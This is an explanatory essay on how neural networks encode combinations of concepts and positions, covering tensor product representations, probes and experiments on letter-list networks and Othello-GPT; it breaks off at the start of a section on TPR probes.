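# How neural networks represent combinations of concepts, and how each concept can be recovered at its position

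## Codes built from concepts and positions

An artificial neural network turns each input into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Each number is the activity of one unit, or artificial neuron, and all further processing is arithmetic on such vectors. But many inputs are combinations of discrete things, such as letters in a word, pieces on a chessboard, or nouns and verbs in the grammatical slots of a sentence. A central problem in interpretability, the study of the inner workings of trained networks, is how a network represents such a combination as a vector and how an observer can recover one part of it.

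A concept is a discrete value that an input can have, such as the letter B, the colour red or the digit 7. A position is the slot that the concept fills, which can be a place in a list, a square, a grammatical role, or an attribute such as colour. A combinatorial code describes each input by the concept in each of several positions.

A four-digit door code has four positions and ten concepts, which makes 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible inputs. A network that has to remember door codes could go about it in three ways. It could keep a separate vector for every whole combination, 10,000 in all, and nothing in the vector for 4071 need recur in the vector for 4072. It could keep a vector for every pair of a digit and a place ("7 in third place"), which makes 40, and add up four of them for each door code. Or it could keep ten vectors for the digits and four for the places, 14 altogether, plus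 one fixed operation that joins any digit to any place. The gap between the three widens quickly with longer lists and larger alphabets:

| What the network stores | n positions, k concepts | 4 positions, 10 digits | 6 positions, 26 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole combinations | kⁿ | 10,000 | 308,915,776 |
| Concept-at-position pairs | n × k | 40 | 156 |
| Reusable concepts and positions | n + k | 14 | 32 |

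The counts matter because a network has to learn whatever it stores. A network that stores whole combinations has no vector for a door code missing from its training data. A network that stores digit-position pairs can represent a new door code as long as it has seen each digit in that position before. Only a network with reusable parts could represent a 7 in third place after seeing 7s only in other places and other digits in third place.

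### Local, compositional and superposed codes

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised toy examples with coloured shapes that show what such codes look like neuron by neuron. Olah (2023) retells them in an informal note, *Distributed Representations*, using neurons that are either on or off. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes.

A local code uses sixteen neurons, one for each coloured shape, such as a red circle or a red square. This is wasteful but flexible. Two active neurons can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time without confusion. A unit in the next layer can also respond to any set of coloured shapes by giving positive weight to their neurons.

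A compositional code needs only eight neurons, four for the colours and four for the shapes. A green square activates "green" and "square". But a single unit in the next layer cannot respond to both black circles and white triangles without also responding to black triangles or white circles. The unit fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Together, a black circle and a white triangle activate "black", "circle", "white" and "triangle" once each, and so do a black triangle and a white circle. The weighted sums for the two pairs therefore have the same total, so no threshold can be below both sums in the first pair and above both in the second.

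The dense code uses four on-off neurons, whose sixteen possible patterns are just enough to give each coloured shape its own. Olah treats this as the extreme case of superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions, in overlapping directions. (A feature is a learned direction or unit whose activity is meant to mark some property of the input.) This code is very compact, but a unit that only takes a weighted sum of the four neurons will usually fail to pick out "red" or "square".

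Olah argues persuasively that composition and superposition are different strategies competing for the same space, rather than points on a scale from less to more distributed. On such a scale, the compositional code would sit halfway between the local code, with sixteen neurons, and the dense code, with four. But the dense code is the local code packed into fewer neurons. Its features are still whole coloured shapes, and it does not represent colour and shape separately. The two strategies compete because m on-off neurons have only 2ᵐ patterns. If n features can occur in every possible combination, the network needs 2ⁿ patterns to keep the combinations apart, so n cannot exceed m. If the features never occur together, each needs only one pattern, and up to 2ᵐ features will fit, though a later layer then needs a nonlinear step to tell them apart.

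Mixtures are possible because real features seldom occur in every combination. An object has only one colour, for example, so patterns that would otherwise stand for several colours at once are free for other uses. In one of Thorpe's examples of a mixed code, neurons A and B together represent green, while D and E together represent square. Different colours share neurons, as do different shapes, but colours and shapes don't share neurons with each other, so the code can still combine a colour with a shape.

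In all these examples, a colour can fill only the colour slot, so "green" and "green as the colour" mean the same thing, and we can't tell a code of concept-slot pairs from a code of reusable parts. We can tell them apart in lists and sentences, because the same letter can appear anywhere in a list and the same noun can be a subject or an object.

### The linear representation hypothesis and the binding problem

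Real networks have continuous activations, and a feature in them is usually better thought of as a direction in activation space than as a single neuron. The linear representation hypothesis generalizes this idea. As *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) states it, every concept c has a vector e(c), and the network represents an input by the sum of the vectors for the concepts in it. If e(dogs) is (2.0, −0.3) and e(jump) is (0.6, 1.8), then "dogs jump" is represented by (2.6, 1.5). A common variant gives each concept a weight. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) writes it as x = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the unit vector of feature i and aᵢ is its strength. When few features are active at once and their directions are nearly perpendicular, the inner product of x with vᵢ is roughly aᵢ, even if there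 are more features than dimensions.

Sums of this kind do turn up in trained networks. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, fed an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The vectors for the first two pictures added up to something close to the vector for the third. Over ten such examples the effect was statistically significant in the network's activations and absent in the raw pixels, so it is the network that makes the pictures add. (Klindt and colleagues call this additivity "superposition" as well, following an older usage. The two senses are related but distinct: vectors can add without there being more features than dimensions.)

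A sum of concept vectors can represent a set, such as an elephant and a ball, but it doesn't record order. Under the hypothesis as stated, "cats chase dogs" becomes e(cats) + e(chase) + e(dogs), and "dogs chase cats" gets exactly the same vector because addition gives the same result in any order. The expressions 4−7 and 7−4 also get the same vector as each other. Thorpe's compositional code has a similar problem once there are two shapes, since a red circle with a blue square activates the same four neurons as a blue circle with a red square. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. They first raised it about the brain, asking how a network of neurons ties each feature to the position or object it belongs to.

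The network could still add vectors and distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats" if it had one vector for cats-as-subject and an unrelated one for cats-as-object. "Cats chase dogs" would then become e(cats-as-subject) + e(chase-as-verb) + e(dogs-as-object). The code with 40 vectors for door codes works the same way. Such a code satisfies the linear representation hypothesis as literally stated, but McCoy and colleagues doubt that large language models use it, because every word would need an independent vector for every position it can occupy.

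The objection is part of a larger argument that Fodor and Pylyshyn made in 1988 in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They thought that any model of the mind has to meet two conditions, and that neural networks, as their advocates then described them, did not. First, mental representations must have a combinatorial syntax and semantics, which means that complex representations contain simpler ones as literal parts, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and their arrangement. Second, mental processes must be sensitive to that structure, so that one operation can derive P from anything of the form "P and Q", however complicated P and Q are. They added that the structure must be physically real and must cause the behaviour. A network in which a unit labelled "A and B" excites a unit labelled "A" does not qualify, because only the label has parts. Fodor and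 Pylyshyn did not deny that a network could implement a symbol system, as it could any other computer, but they claimed that it would then be only the machinery that runs the symbol system and not an alternative to it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn considered features that pair a concept with a role. Suppose the belief that John loves Mary is represented by the features John-subject, loves and Mary-object. If the belief that Bill hates Sally is added, the combined set is the same as for the beliefs that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary, because it doesn't record whether Mary is loved or hated. More specific features, such as one for being the agent of a hating of Sally, would remove the ambiguity, but then the number of features would approach the number of sentences in the language. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this a "grotesque explosion of primitives". The only solution they saw was to give the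 features internal structure, which would concede their point that representations need such structure.

### Tensor product representations

Smolensky (1990) replied in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* by building that structure out of vectors. He calls the concept a filler and the position a role, and describes a structure as a set of role-filler pairs. The string "aba" has the filler a in the first and third roles and b in the second. Every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. The tensor product f⊗r binds a filler to a role. For two ordinary vectors, it is the table of all products of an entry of f with an entry of r. The sum of these tables, Σ f⊗r, is the tensor product representation (TPR) of the structure.

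A small example has two roles and two fillers. Let the role vectors be (1, 0) for "first" and (1, 1) for "second", and let the fillers be A = (2, 1) and B = (0, 3). With the entries of the filler running down and those of the role running across, "A first" is the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 0), and "B second" is the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (3, 3). Their sum represents "A first, B second":

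- top row: (2, 0)
- bottom row: (4, 3)

The 4 in the bottom row is a blend of both letters, but an operation called unbinding recovers each one. Each role has an unbinding vector, whose inner product is 1 with that role's vector and 0 with every other role vector. Here the unbinding vectors are (1, −1) for "first" and (0, 1) for "second". Multiplying the matrix by (1, −1) gives 2 − 0 = 2 from the top row and 4 − 3 = 1 from the bottom row, which is A. Multiplying by (0, 1) gives (0, 3), which is B. Swapping the letters to "B first, A second" gives a different matrix, with rows (2, 2) and (4, 1), so the code preserves order, which a plain sum would lose. Multiplying by the same two unbinding vectors now gives B and then A.

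Smolensky proved that unbinding is exact whenever each role has at most one filler and the role vectors in use are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The vectors need not be perpendicular, as the example shows. If the role vectors are the columns of a matrix, the unbinding vectors are the rows of its inverse, or of its pseudoinverse if the matrix is not square. Linearly independent role vectors must have at least as many entries as there are roles, so four positions need role vectors with at least four entries. Filler vectors can have fewer entries than there are fillers. Ten digits can have three-dimensional vectors as long as the vectors differ, and a door code with four-entry role vectors then takes up 4 × 3 = 12 numbers.

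If an observer multiplies the matrix above by the role vector for "first", (1, 0), instead of its unbinding vector, (1, −1), the result is (2, 4), which is A plus the whole of B. Smolensky calls this leakage intrusion. The share of a wrong filler, relative to the right one, equals the inner product of the two role vectors divided by the squared length of the vector for the role being read, which here is 1 divided by 1. Intrusion is zero when the roles are perpendicular and small when they are nearly perpendicular. A network that can tolerate some error can therefore use more roles than its role space has dimensions, which is superposition applied to positions instead of features.

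A real network's activations won't look like a neat table with fillers down the side, so McCoy and colleagues work with linearly transformed TPRs, W(Σ f⊗r) + b, where W is a matrix that acts on the flattened table and b is a constant vector. They give two reasons. First, a network whose activation vectors have 127 entries, a prime number, could not hold a basic TPR unless the filler vectors or the role vectors had only one entry each. Second, a network may hold the same structure in shuffled, rotated or stretched form, which doesn't change its content, just as giving a height in feet instead of metres doesn't change the height. A later layer can undo the transformation with its own weights.

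An observer also has to undo W before unbinding. In one set-up of Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, the table has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries and the activation vector has only 256, so in general W has no inverse. An approximate inverse nevertheless worked well in most of their tests. They offer no firm explanation, but suggest that the tables that actually occur fill only a small part of the available space. A count of dimensions supports this, since 20 symbols in 6 places make 120 pairs, and sums of 120 fixed tables can span at most 120 dimensions.

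The matrix W makes it harder to distinguish a code that reuses each digit across places from a table with a separate vector for each digit-place pair, as in the door-code example. If each of the ten digits and each of the four places has its own unit, the tensor product of a digit and a place is a 10 × 4 grid with a single 1 in it. W can send each of the 40 possible grids to any vector, so the result can be any table of pairs. The same holds for any ten linearly independent fillers and four linearly independent roles. A good fit of a linearly transformed TPR to a network therefore rules out an arbitrary table of whole combinations, but it doesn't show that the network reuses its digits across places. To show reuse, either the fitted vectors must have too few dimensions to allow a free choice for every pair, or the fit must predict pairs that were left out of the fitting. McCoy and colleagues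 argue for reuse in the second way.

A network may still fail on new combinations even when a prediction of this kind correctly describes its code. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with word2vec, an early system that looks up one learned vector per word. Its vectors are supposed to obey regularities such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. But if the word "queen" had been missing from the training text, its vector would have been arbitrary, however regular the other vectors were.

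The formula also leaves open what the roles are. Smolensky shows why this matters with an example much like Fodor and Pylyshyn's two beliefs. If the pairs ab and cd are represented together with the roles "first" and "second", the sum contains a and c as first letters and b and d as second letters, so it is identical to the sum for ad and cb. If the role of a letter is instead "comes before b" or "comes before d", the two sums differ. But roles that depend on neighbours can also fail to distinguish strings. When the role is "between this letter and that one", the strings aaa and aaaa contain the same set of role-filler pairs. The number of such roles also grows quickly, which Smolensky handles by building the roles themselves out of tensor products. TPRs therefore seem to meet the demand for structured parts, provided that the roles are rich enough for the structures in question. Researchers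 have to find out case by case which roles a trained network uses.

The tensor product is one of several ways to bind two vectors. Its main inconvenience is that binding two vectors of length n produces n² numbers, and most of the alternatives, known as vector symbolic architectures, are attempts to avoid this. Holographic reduced representations combine the vectors by circular convolution, which adds up the n² products along wrapped diagonals to give a vector of length n. Binary schemes rearrange the entries of one vector of zeros and ones, then add it to the other modulo 2. Wattenberg and Viégas also discuss a simpler method, additive matrix binding, which represents the ordered pair (x, y) by Ax + By, where A and B are fixed matrices. They note that this resembles the output of an attention layer, the part of a language model that moves information between words. Additive matrix binding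 can also be written as a tensor product representation (TPR) followed by a linear transformation W. If the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), W consists of two blocks, A and B. According to McCoy and colleagues, all the major vector symbolic schemes are special cases of this form, given suitable fillers, roles and W. A good TPR fit is therefore evidence that a network uses some scheme in this family, but it doesn't show which one.

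### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

Researchers rarely know a network's filler and role vectors in advance, and they mostly use three kinds of tool to look for them. One is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict a known concept from the activations, such as the digit in third place. If the activations form a TPR, the probe can work by unbinding, and Zhang and McCoy derive its weights directly from the unbinding vector and the fillers. But a probe can succeed even when the code has no feature for the concept. In Thorpe's local code, a probe can detect red perfectly by adding up the activations of the neurons for all the red shapes, though Olah remarks that it would be odd to say that code has a feature for red.

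A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to reconstruct another network's activations from a few active features out of a large learned set. Klindt and colleagues trace the idea to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long vector with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements. Compressed sensing gives the conditions under which features in superposition can be recovered. An SAE can be trained without naming the concepts beforehand, but someone has to interpret the features afterwards. Binding can also cause the SAE to learn a separate feature for the same concept in each position.

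Causal interventions test whether a network uses a proposed code. The researcher edits an activation, for example by subtracting "A first" and adding "B first", or by copying in the activation from a run on a different input (activation patching), and checks whether the output changes as the code predicts. Fodor and Pylyshyn's condition that structure must cause behaviour calls for this kind of evidence, because a researcher may be able to read a pattern from the activations that the network never uses.

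## Lists of letters in small networks

To copy a short list of letters, a network needs to track just which letters are in the list and where each one is. We know these concepts and their positions in advance, so the only open question is how the network encodes them. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) started with tasks of this kind in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, using lists of up to six digits. In 2026, McCoy and colleagues repeated the work with letters and more types of network, named the method DISCOVER, and then applied it to large language models.

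Each network has an encoder, which turns the list into a vector called the encoding, and a decoder, which produces the output from the encoding. In the 2018 experiments both were recurrent, meaning they handled one item at a time and updated a vector of activations, the hidden state, at every step. The encoding was the encoder's hidden state after the last item.

### Fitting a code to the encodings

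DISCOVER starts with a guess about what the positions are, called a role scheme. The researcher then fits a linearly transformed TPR, W(Σ f⊗r) + b, to the network's encodings, adjusting the letter vectors, the role vectors, W and b to minimize the squared difference between the formula's vectors and the encodings. For each test list, the decoder then receives the formula's vector instead of the encoder's, with no further training. The substitution accuracy is the share of test lists for which the decoder still produces the whole correct output.

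If the roles are places counted from the left, the formula requires the vector for QMZ, minus the vector for QS, plus the vector for VS, to equal the vector for VMZ, whatever the fitted values are. A network's actual vectors need not satisfy this equation, so the formula can fail to describe them.

The 2026 experiments compared five role schemes, which assign the following roles to the list Q M Z C:

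| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C | Roles for lists of 1–6 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth | 6 |
| Right-to-left | fourth-to-last | third-to-last | second-to-last | last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | first and fourth-to-last | second and third-to-last | third and second-to-last | fourth and last | 21 |
| Neighbouring letters | between the start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and the end | 729 |
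| Bag of words | present | present | present | present | 1 |

In the bidirectional scheme, first of three and first of four are different roles, so lists of one to six letters have 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 roles. A neighbour role depends on what is on each side of a letter, which can be any of the 26 letters or the edge of the list, so there are 27 × 27 = 729 neighbour roles. The bag of words serves as the null hypothesis that the encoding ignores order.

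The 2018 experiments tried these schemes on networks built from gated recurrent units (GRUs), in which learned gates control how much of each entry of the hidden state to overwrite at each step. Besides copying, the tasks were reversing the list, sorting it, and interleaving it, which means taking items alternately from the two ends, so that Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z. The substitution accuracies, averaged over five networks per task, were:

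| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Neighbours | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Reverse | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Interleave | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Sort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The roles vary with the task. A network that copies a list represents positions counted mainly from the left, while one that reverses a list represents positions counted from the right, even though its encoder reads from the left and each new item changes the right-hand count of all the earlier ones. The roles seem to depend mostly on the decoder, as McCoy and colleagues found in 2018 when they tested every combination of three encoder types and three decoder types.

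None of the role schemes gave a good fit for the type of network whose encoder and decoder each ran in both directions. This type also copied only 83% of lists correctly, perhaps because its 60 units were split into two halves of 30. It may have used a role scheme that nobody tried, some code other than a TPR, or no consistent code at all.

The 2026 study was much larger. McCoy and colleagues used lists of one to six letters, with repeats allowed, and trained ten networks for each combination of three tasks (copying, reversing and interleaving) and four architectures. The first two architectures were the GRU and the multilayer perceptron, which takes in the whole list at once and passes it through a fixed series of layers. The third was the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, whose encoder produces one vector per letter. Since each of those vectors may need to hold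 only a single letter, they added a fourth architecture, a "bottleneck" transformer, whose decoder receives only the vector at the first position, so that vector has to hold the whole list.

Bidirectional roles fit closely in all twelve combinations of network type and task. The lowest average was 0.973, for bottleneck transformers that reverse, and the other eleven averaged above 0.99. The 729 neighbour roles fit worse than the 21 bidirectional ones in all twelve, so having more vectors to adjust doesn't by itself produce a better fit. Of the two one-sided schemes, left-to-right usually fit better for copying and right-to-left for reversing, and neither fit well in most of the interleaving networks.

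McCoy and colleagues also trained networks to put the letters in alphabetical order, a task where the original order doesn't matter. The bag of words did at least reasonably well in every architecture. Bidirectional roles still did better in most of them, which suggests that the networks had not discarded order completely. The fits were less close than for the other tasks, and the best scheme for the ordinary transformer, with roles for alphabetical rank, reached only 0.871.

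A good fit shows that the roles in a scheme are enough to describe the network's representations, but the network may not distinguish all of them. If a network encodes positions only from the left, for example, the fit can give "first of three" and "first of four" the same vector, and do likewise for the other places, which makes the bidirectional scheme equivalent to the left-to-right one. Any scheme can also become equivalent to a bag of words if all its roles have the same vector, which is probably why the five accuracies for sorting are so close together. The failures are therefore more informative about positions than the successes. An accuracy of 0.06 for left-to-right roles is strong evidence that the reversing networks don't simply encode positions from the left, but an accuracy of 1.00 for bidirectional roles is consistent with encoding them from both ends or only from the right.

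Finding the roles that a network actually distinguishes would require merging or removing roles until the accuracy dropped. For example, in the copying networks of 2018, merging all the bidirectional roles that share a left-hand count gives the left-to-right scheme, and the accuracy falls from 0.99 to 0.87. These networks therefore make some use of the count from the right, but not much. In 2026, McCoy and colleagues wanted to know whether any TPR would work, so they did not reduce the number of roles in their fits.

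Substitution accuracy also measures only the part of the encoding that affects the decoder's output. Zhang and McCoy fitted a TPR to the encodings of a plain recurrent network that reverses lists. The decoder got every test list right when given the TPR's vectors, although the TPR accounted for only 83% of the variance in the encodings.

### Editing and withholding single pairs

McCoy and colleagues also edit a single letter in the encoding to test whether the decoder responds separately to each part, which replacing the whole encoding doesn't test. Suppose a network that reverses lists has encoded W X C. They subtract the fitted vector for C in the third place from the network's own encoding, add the fitted vector for D in the third place, and pass the result to the decoder. If the encoding is a sum of vectors for letter-position pairs, only the first letter of the output should change,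 from C X W to D X W. The edit shifts every entry of the encoding by a calculated amount, so it doesn't assume that each letter is stored in particular units.

These edits succeeded almost every time in multilayer perceptrons, GRUs and bottleneck transformers, on all three tasks. In an ordinary transformer each vector holds one pair, so the edit would overwrite the whole vector. The edits' success is good evidence that the pairs cause the behaviour, as Fodor and Pylyshyn required. But a network that had memorized an unrelated vector for every letter in every place would also pass this test, because the fit could learn each vector separately and the edits would swap them correctly.

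McCoy and colleagues separate the two possibilities by withholding pairs from the fit. During fitting, A never appears in the first place, B never in the second, and so on up to F in the sixth. The same goes for the matching places counted from the right. The test lists all have six letters and contain some of the withheld pairs. The experiment tests whether the network's vector for "A first" can be predicted from its vectors for A in other places and for other letters in the first place. It doesn't test whether the network can handle new pairs, since the network was trained on all of them. If the network had memorized each pair separately, those other vectors would provide no basis for the prediction.

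Some successes would still occur by luck, and the baseline for these is deliberately set high. For example, in the list A M C D Q W, suppose the fit was made without any examples of A first, C third or D fourth. The baseline assumes that M, Q and W are placed correctly and that A, C and D are known to be the remaining letters, but not which goes where. Three letters can fill three empty places in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, and only one is right. With n withheld pairs, the chance of a correct list is 1/n!. For one withheld pair this is 1, because the remaining letter can only go in the one empty place, so success on such lists proves nothing. The chance is 1/2 for two pairs, 1/6 for three and 1/24, or about 4%, for four, which is the most in any test list. Guessing each missing letter from the whole alphabet would succeed far less often.

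To check that the test works, McCoy and colleagues built two kinds of encoder with known codes. One was an explicit TPR with random letter and role vectors, and the other used an unrelated random vector for each letter-role pair. They trained only the decoders, which learned to copy with over 99% accuracy in both cases. When no pairs were missing, DISCOVER fitted both kinds well, so ordinary substitution accuracy doesn't distinguish them. When pairs were missing, DISCOVER generalized to them with the TPR encoder but failed completely with the other.

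The fit can memorize pairs if its letter vectors and role vectors are linearly independent, as in the door-code example. In the letter experiments both kinds of vector had 20 entries, which is nearly enough for the vectors of 26 letters and 21 roles to be linearly independent. McCoy and colleagues therefore added a penalty that encourages the fit to leave whole dimensions of the letter and role vectors unused. On lists with two withheld pairs, the penalty raised accuracy from 0.54, barely above the baseline, to 0.97 for bottleneck transformers that interleave, and from 0.77 to 0.98 for GRUs that copy. The multilayer perceptrons scored 1.00 without any penalty. Since the penalty changes only the fit and not the network's encodings, any regularity it helps to find was already in the encodings.

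Average accuracy was well above the baseline in eleven of the twelve combinations when several pairs were missing. Some combinations stayed close to perfect with all four test pairs withheld, while others varied a lot from run to run. These networks seem to build their encodings from reusable letters and positions, at least for pairs they were trained on.

Only the ordinary transformer trained to interleave failed to beat the baseline. McCoy and colleagues note that such a failure could come from noise or some other extraneous factor, so it isn't proof that the network memorized pairs. The same type of network scored 1.00 on lists with two other withheld pairs, B second and E fifth, which the researchers had set aside for choosing the strength of the penalty, so the failure may depend on which pairs are withheld.

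### Positions marked by magnitude

A network can also reuse its letters across positions without giving each position its own direction. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs with 48 to 1,024 units to repeat lists of up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30. Even the smallest networks repeated 95% of the test lists perfectly.

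Csordás and colleagues first looked for a separate linear subspace for each position, meaning a set of directions in the hidden state that holds the symbol at that position and nothing else. They learned a rotation of the hidden state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. Then they copied the dimensions for some positions from the encoding of one list into the encoding of another, and checked whether the decoder produced the corresponding mixture of the two lists. When this failed in the smaller networks, they tried subspaces for pairs of adjacent symbols. A third kind of edit, which they designed after looking at the gates, treats position as a matter of scale. The table gives the accuracy of all three by number of units:

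| Edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| One subspace per adjacent pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Symbol vectors scaled by position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

In a network with 1,024 units, the gates shut sharply at different steps for different groups of units, and each group keeps what it held when its gates shut. In a network with 64 units, the gates close gradually and together, so each new symbol enters the hidden state at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call this second form an onion representation because the decoder has to peel it layer by layer.

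A two-letter example shows how the peeling works. Let A be (1, 0) and B be (0, 1), and let the scales for the three places be 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The list A B A is then represented as (1.01, 0.1). The entry for A is larger, so the decoder outputs A. It receives this A as its next input and subtracts (1, 0), which leaves (0.01, 0.1). The entry for B is now larger, so the decoder outputs B and then subtracts (0, 0.1). This leaves (0.01, 0), so the last output is A.

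No linear probe can read the second letter from this code. That letter is A when the first entry is close to 0.1 or 1.1, and B when it is close to 0 or 1, and no single threshold separates the two cases. The second entry adds no information, because it is always 1.11 minus the first.

The third edit in the table replaces one symbol by adding the difference between the new and old symbols' vectors, multiplied by a scale for the position. The scale for position j is gγʲ + βj + b, with g, γ, β and b learned separately for each unit. The exponential term matters most. Fixing γ and β at 1 reduced accuracy in the 64-unit networks from 87% to 21%.

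Probes support the same conclusion. Neither linear probes nor small neural networks could decode the encodings of the 64-unit GRUs when they had to predict all the symbols at once, but probes that fed each predicted symbol back in could. GRUs of the same size that never received their own outputs during training learned position subspaces instead. A small network therefore seems to learn the onion code only if its decoder can peel off one symbol at a time. The onion code needs only 30 directions for 30 symbols in nine positions, whereas a separate direction for each symbol in each position would require 270 directions in a 64-dimensional space.

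The high accuracies in the table's last row are not enough to identify an onion code, because the scaled edit also works in the largest networks, which have a subspace for each position. The case for an onion code in the small networks also depends on the failure of the subspace edits and the one-shot probes. The code is of limited use, because the decoder must remove the first four symbols before it can read the fifth. Csordás and colleagues say that the code suits recall in forward or reverse order, and they leave open whether networks trained on more realistic tasks use anything like it.

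They present the onion code as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, according to which networks encode every concept as a direction. Zhang and McCoy reply that TPRs can accommodate such codes. They trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, relatives of the GRU with a second state vector) to copy and reverse lists of six symbols. TPRs with left-to-right roles reached an average substitution accuracy of 99.97%. Linear probes read almost every symbol from the plain recurrent networks, but they identified the first symbol in only 58.7% of lists in the reversing GRU and 65.9% in the reversing LSTM. The decoder could therefore work from the TPR's vector even where a linear probe often couldn't identify the first symbol from the encoding.

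The reply seems right about the form of the code. Csordás and colleagues rebuild an encoding by multiplying each symbol's vector by the scale for its position and adding the results, which is a sum of bound fillers and roles. In the toy version, the role vectors are the numbers 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Three role vectors with one entry each can't be linearly independent, so exact unbinding is impossible, though every list still gets its own vector. If the scales differ from unit to unit, the products lie on the diagonal of the tensor product, and W can pick them out. The counterexample refutes the claim that a linear probe can always read each position separately. It doesn't refute the claim that networks bind reusable concepts to reusable positions, since the onion uses the same 30 symbol vectors at all nine positions.

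The experimental evidence is weaker. Zhang and McCoy's networks had 256 units for 20 × 6 = 120 symbol-position pairs, so they had enough units for every pair, and Zhang and McCoy did not test whether the networks mark positions by magnitude. The probe results are a hint that the GRU does so to some extent. When it reverses a list, probe accuracy rises steadily from 58.7% for the first symbol, which it outputs last, to 100% for the last two, which it outputs first. Peeling would produce this pattern, but other codes might too. The letter GRUs that McCoy and colleagues fitted in 2026 have 64 units, which is closer to the size of the counterexample. Their bidirectional fits were above 0.99, but a good fit is compatible with either kind of code, and their lists had at most six letters. A more direct test would be to fit a TPR to the 48-unit and 64-unit networks of Csordás and colleagues and check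 whether the fitted role vectors shrink along a shared direction from one position to the next.

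## The board inside a network trained on Othello moves

A network that learns Othello from lists of moves has to work out what is on each square, whereas the network in the letter tasks received every letter in its place and only had to keep track of them. In Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on a board of 8 × 8 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game. Each square is black, white or empty, so there are 64 positions, three concepts and 192 concept-at-position pairs. A simple program can compute the true board after every move, which gives researchers a known code to compare with the network's activations.

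### From black and white to current player and opponent

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, received each game as a list of squares, such as D3 or E3, and learned to predict the next one. Its training data didn't include the rules or indicate that there was a board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorized games can't explain this, because a second network, trained without any games that open with C5 (a quarter of the game tree), had an error rate of 0.02%.

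Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, slightly better than on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. To test whether the network used this information, they adjusted its activations until the nonlinear probe's prediction for one square changed. The network's predictions then mostly matched the legal moves on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 missing or wrong moves per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked equally well for boards that legal play can never reach. This is good evidence against a code that stores whole boards, since those boards could not have appeared in training. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but nonlinearly.

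In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that linear probes had done poorly because of the choice of concepts. Probes for black, white and empty never got above 75% accuracy. When they relabelled each disc as belonging to the current player or to the opponent, linear probes reached 99.6%.

The reason is that a black disc belongs to the current player on black's turn and to the opponent on white's. If the network has a direction that separates the current player's discs on D3 from the opponent's, a black disc on D3 moves the activation one way along it on black's turns and the opposite way on white's. This direction alone therefore can't separate black from white, but a nonlinear probe can combine it with whose turn it is to recover the disc's color. The linear black-and-white probe could still recognize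 empty squares, which probably accounts for much of its 75% accuracy.

With discs labeled as the current player's or the opponent's, Nanda and colleagues could edit the network's representation of the board by adding a probe's direction to the activations. Changing a disc's owner this way gave an average of 0.10 errors, and removing a disc gave 0.02, compared with about 2.7 when they left the activations alone. They also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves, or only to the opponent's, which is further evidence that the network itself uses these categories. They warn that researchers can easily project their own preconceptions onto a network. When a probe fails, the researcher may have tested for the wrong concepts.

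A probe's high accuracy can also mislead, because much of the board is predictable without tracking flips. A square that nobody has played on is empty (apart from the four in the centre, which start full), and a disc just played probably still has its original colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with a baseline that uses whether, when and by whom each square was played, but doesn't simulate flips. The linear probe closes 92% of the gap between this baseline and perfect accuracy, so its accuracy doesn't come mainly from such shortcuts.

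The network may not rely only on its board representation to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Edits to the board representation still worked in the second half of the game, so the network still uses it then, perhaps alongside simpler rules for crowded boards.

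### A probe that factors squares and states

By 2023, researchers could read and edit each of the 192 square-state pairs. But they could do this with a separate direction for each pair, without knowing whether the directions shared parts. The directions for "D3 is empty" and "D3 is the opponent's" might have a common component for D3, or might be unrelated. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) looks for shared parts with a probe modelled on Smolensky's tensor products.

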